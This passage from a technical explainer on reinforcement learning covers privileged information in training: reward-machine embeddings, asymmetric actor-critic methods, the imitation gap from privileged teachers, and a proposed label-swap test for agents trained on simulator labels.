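In ARM-FM, the policy receives the observation and an embedding of the machine's current state. The embedding is a vector that represents the meaning of a short natural-language instruction attached to that state. The labeling functions read the simulator, as the code examined earlier shows. In the door task, the instruction might change from "pull the lever" to "go through the open door" the moment the door opens, so the embedding would reveal as much as the label does.

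Creus Castanyer and colleagues tested how much this input helps by training one agent on up to ten XLand-MiniGrid tasks at once. With both the machine's rewards and the embeddings, the agent kept a high success rate on ten tasks. With the rewards alone it learned but struggled, and with the embeddings alone its performance fell quickly as they added tasks. A designer who follows the objection and keeps only the rewards may therefore get an agent that performs worse. The difference could be smaller with a single task, where the policy doesn't need the embedding to identify the task.

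They also gave a trained agent a new machine for an unseen task made up of familiar subtasks, and the agent solved the task without further training. The machine and its labeling functions ran throughout this test, which works in a simulator, but on a robot these functions would have no `env` to read.

### Giving the hidden facts to the critic

Many reinforcement learning algorithms train two networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts how much reward will follow. The critic's predictions guide the actor's updates, and only the actor is needed after training. A designer can therefore give the critic information that the agent will never have.

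In *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning*, Pinto, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) gave the critic the full simulator state and the actor only images. In their hardest simulated task, a robot arm had to pick up a block and hold it at a given point in the air. The arm received a reward of 1 whenever the block was close enough to that point, and half of the training episodes started with the block already in its grip. Giving the critic the full state improved performance significantly. Pinto and colleagues also varied the textures, lighting and camera position in the simulator, and the resulting policies worked on a real arm without training on real images.

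This is good evidence that privileged information can speed up learning, but we can learn little from it about unseen doors. As Baisero and Amato point out, each image showed practically the whole workspace with nothing in the way, so the actor could see almost everything the critic was given.

A critic that receives only the state can mislead the actor when something relevant is hidden from the agent. Suppose the agent at the lever follows the four-pull policy and the door opens on the first pull. The agent doesn't know the door is open, so it will pull three more times and needs 13 more steps in total. After its fourth pull, it needs only 10. The environment state is the same in both cases, with the agent at the lever and the door open, so the critic has to predict the same value for both. Baisero and Amato prove that for agents with memory, the value of a state is in general not well defined,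 and that when it is, using it can bias the actor's updates.

They remove the bias by giving the critic the history as well as the state. They tested this on tasks where the agent has to gather information first, such as finding out from a beacon's colour which of two exits is the good one. The new critic led to better policies, faster learning or both, compared with a state-only critic and with no privileged information. *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion* (2026) applies the idea to a drone that chases a target using its camera, and lets the critic reuse the actor's memory network.

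The same split should work for reward machines, though none of these papers tries it. The critic would receive the true machine state and the history, while the policy would receive only an estimate of that state. The simulator labels could then speed up learning without making the agent depend on them.

### Copying a teacher with more information

Another common approach is to train or program a teacher that uses privileged information and then train a student to copy its actions from ordinary observations. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, use an example called Poisoned Doors to show how badly this can fail. An agent faces $N$ doors. The first hides a reward of 1 but needs a code, which the agent has to learn by trial and error. The others open without a code. One of them, chosen at random in each episode, hides a reward of 2,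 and the rest carry a penalty of 2.

The best an agent can do without knowing the good door is to learn the code and earn 1. A teacher that knows the good door always opens it at once. A student that copies this teacher learns to choose at random among the free doors, with an expected reward of

$$-2\,\frac{N-3}{N-1},$$

or about −0.67 for four doors. It never learns the code, because the teacher never enters it.

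Weihs and colleagues call the difference between the teacher's policy and the student's the imitation gap. They prove that a student with observation $o$ ends up with the average of the teacher's policies over all states that produce $o$. For the door around the corner, this average is easy to work out. Among a teacher's episodes that reach an $n$th pull, that pull opens the door in half and fails in the other half. The student therefore learns to walk off with probability ½ after every pull, no matter how many pulls it has made. One trip in three ends at a closed door. If the student then returns to the lever and starts again, it needs 23 steps on average, compared with 15.6 for the best policy that uses the same observations. (The teacher's episodes contain no closed door to return from, so a real student might do something worse.)

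Imitation isn't always a mistake, as the results below show. ADVISOR is the method that Weihs and colleagues propose.

| Task | Measure | Reinforcement learning only | Imitation only | ADVISOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned Doors | reward | 0 | −0.59 | 1 |
| Lava Crossing (MiniGrid) | reward | 0 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Wall Crossing (MiniGrid) | reward | 0.09 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Finding a named object in a simulated home | success | 31.6% | 13.6% | 29.9% |

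In the two crossing tasks, the agent rarely reached the goal by trial and error within a million steps, so a teacher helped a great deal. The student could evidently reproduce most of what the teacher did. In the object search task, imitation did less than half as well as reinforcement learning, and ADVISOR's main advantage was faster learning. After a tenth of the training, ADVISOR succeeded 22.7% of the time, compared with 11.1% for reinforcement learning.

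In another gridworld, Weihs and colleagues varied how far the teacher and student could see and trained 25 students for each combination. Students were close to optimal when the teacher saw as far as they did, but did much worse when the teacher saw even slightly further.

ADVISOR trains an auxiliary actor to predict the teacher's action from the student's observations. In states where the prediction is good, the student mostly imitates the teacher, and in other states it mostly learns from reward. Training the auxiliary actor in effect checks whether the student's observations contain enough information to predict the teacher's action, much as training a classifier checks whether images contain enough information to detect an event.

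### The label-swap test

To find out whether a trained agent depends on labels it won't have later, one can train it with simulator labels and then test it with labels computed from its observations. The comparison needs three runs:

1. Train and test with a machine state from simulator labels.
2. Take the same trained agent and test it with a machine state from observations.
3. Train a new agent with a machine state from observations, and test it the same way.

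All three change only the policy's input. The true labels should still be used to compute the reward during training and to judge whether the agent succeeded.

Vamplew and Foale give a small example with this structure. They study agents with several objectives, whose policies take the rewards so far as an input, much as a reward-machine policy takes the machine state. In the example, the agent collects two kinds of points, and its score is the smaller total. It can take a safe path that gives three points of each kind, or it can gamble. The gamble gives four points of one kind at random, and then the agent chooses which kind to add four more of. An agent that sees the first result adds the other kind and scores 4. If the same policy is instead given the predictions of a reward model, which are the average of two points of each kind, it adds the wrong kind half of the time and scores 2 on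 average. An agent trained with the reward model takes the safe path and scores 3.

| Machine state or rewards in training | In testing | Door around the corner | Vamplew and Foale's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 12 steps | 4 |
| true | from observations or a model | never finishes | 2 |
| from observations or a model | the same | 15.6 steps | 3 |

The 15.6 steps assume that the agent has memory. These results are calculated, not experimental, but they show what to look for. If the swap makes no difference, the agent either has a good detector or ignores the machine state. If the swapped agent fails and the retrained one succeeds, the task is feasible and the first agent learned to rely on the simulator labels. The fix is to train on observation labels from the start, as Vamplew and Foale recommend for reward models. If both fail, the detector may be poor, the learning algorithm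 may be too weak, or the task may really need the hidden fact. The difference between the first and third runs estimates how much the missing information reduces performance.

A failure after the swap also has two possible causes. The agent may lack a fact it needs, or it may receive a combination of inputs it has never seen, such as standing in front of an open door while the machine is still in $u_0$. A short period of further training with the new labels would probably fix the second problem but not the first.

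No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have trained reward-machine agents on true labels and then tested them with a model's labels, although such a result could easily go unnoticed in an appendix. Parac, Ardon and colleagues came closest by comparing agents given true labels with agents given a vision-language model's labels. As they describe it, each agent used the same source of labels in training and testing, so the comparison doesn't show how an agent trained on true labels would cope with the model's. Their noise experiment doesn't show this either, because each agent faced the same error rate in training and testing. The missing test would need no new training, because the agents already trained on true labels could be tested with the model's labels.
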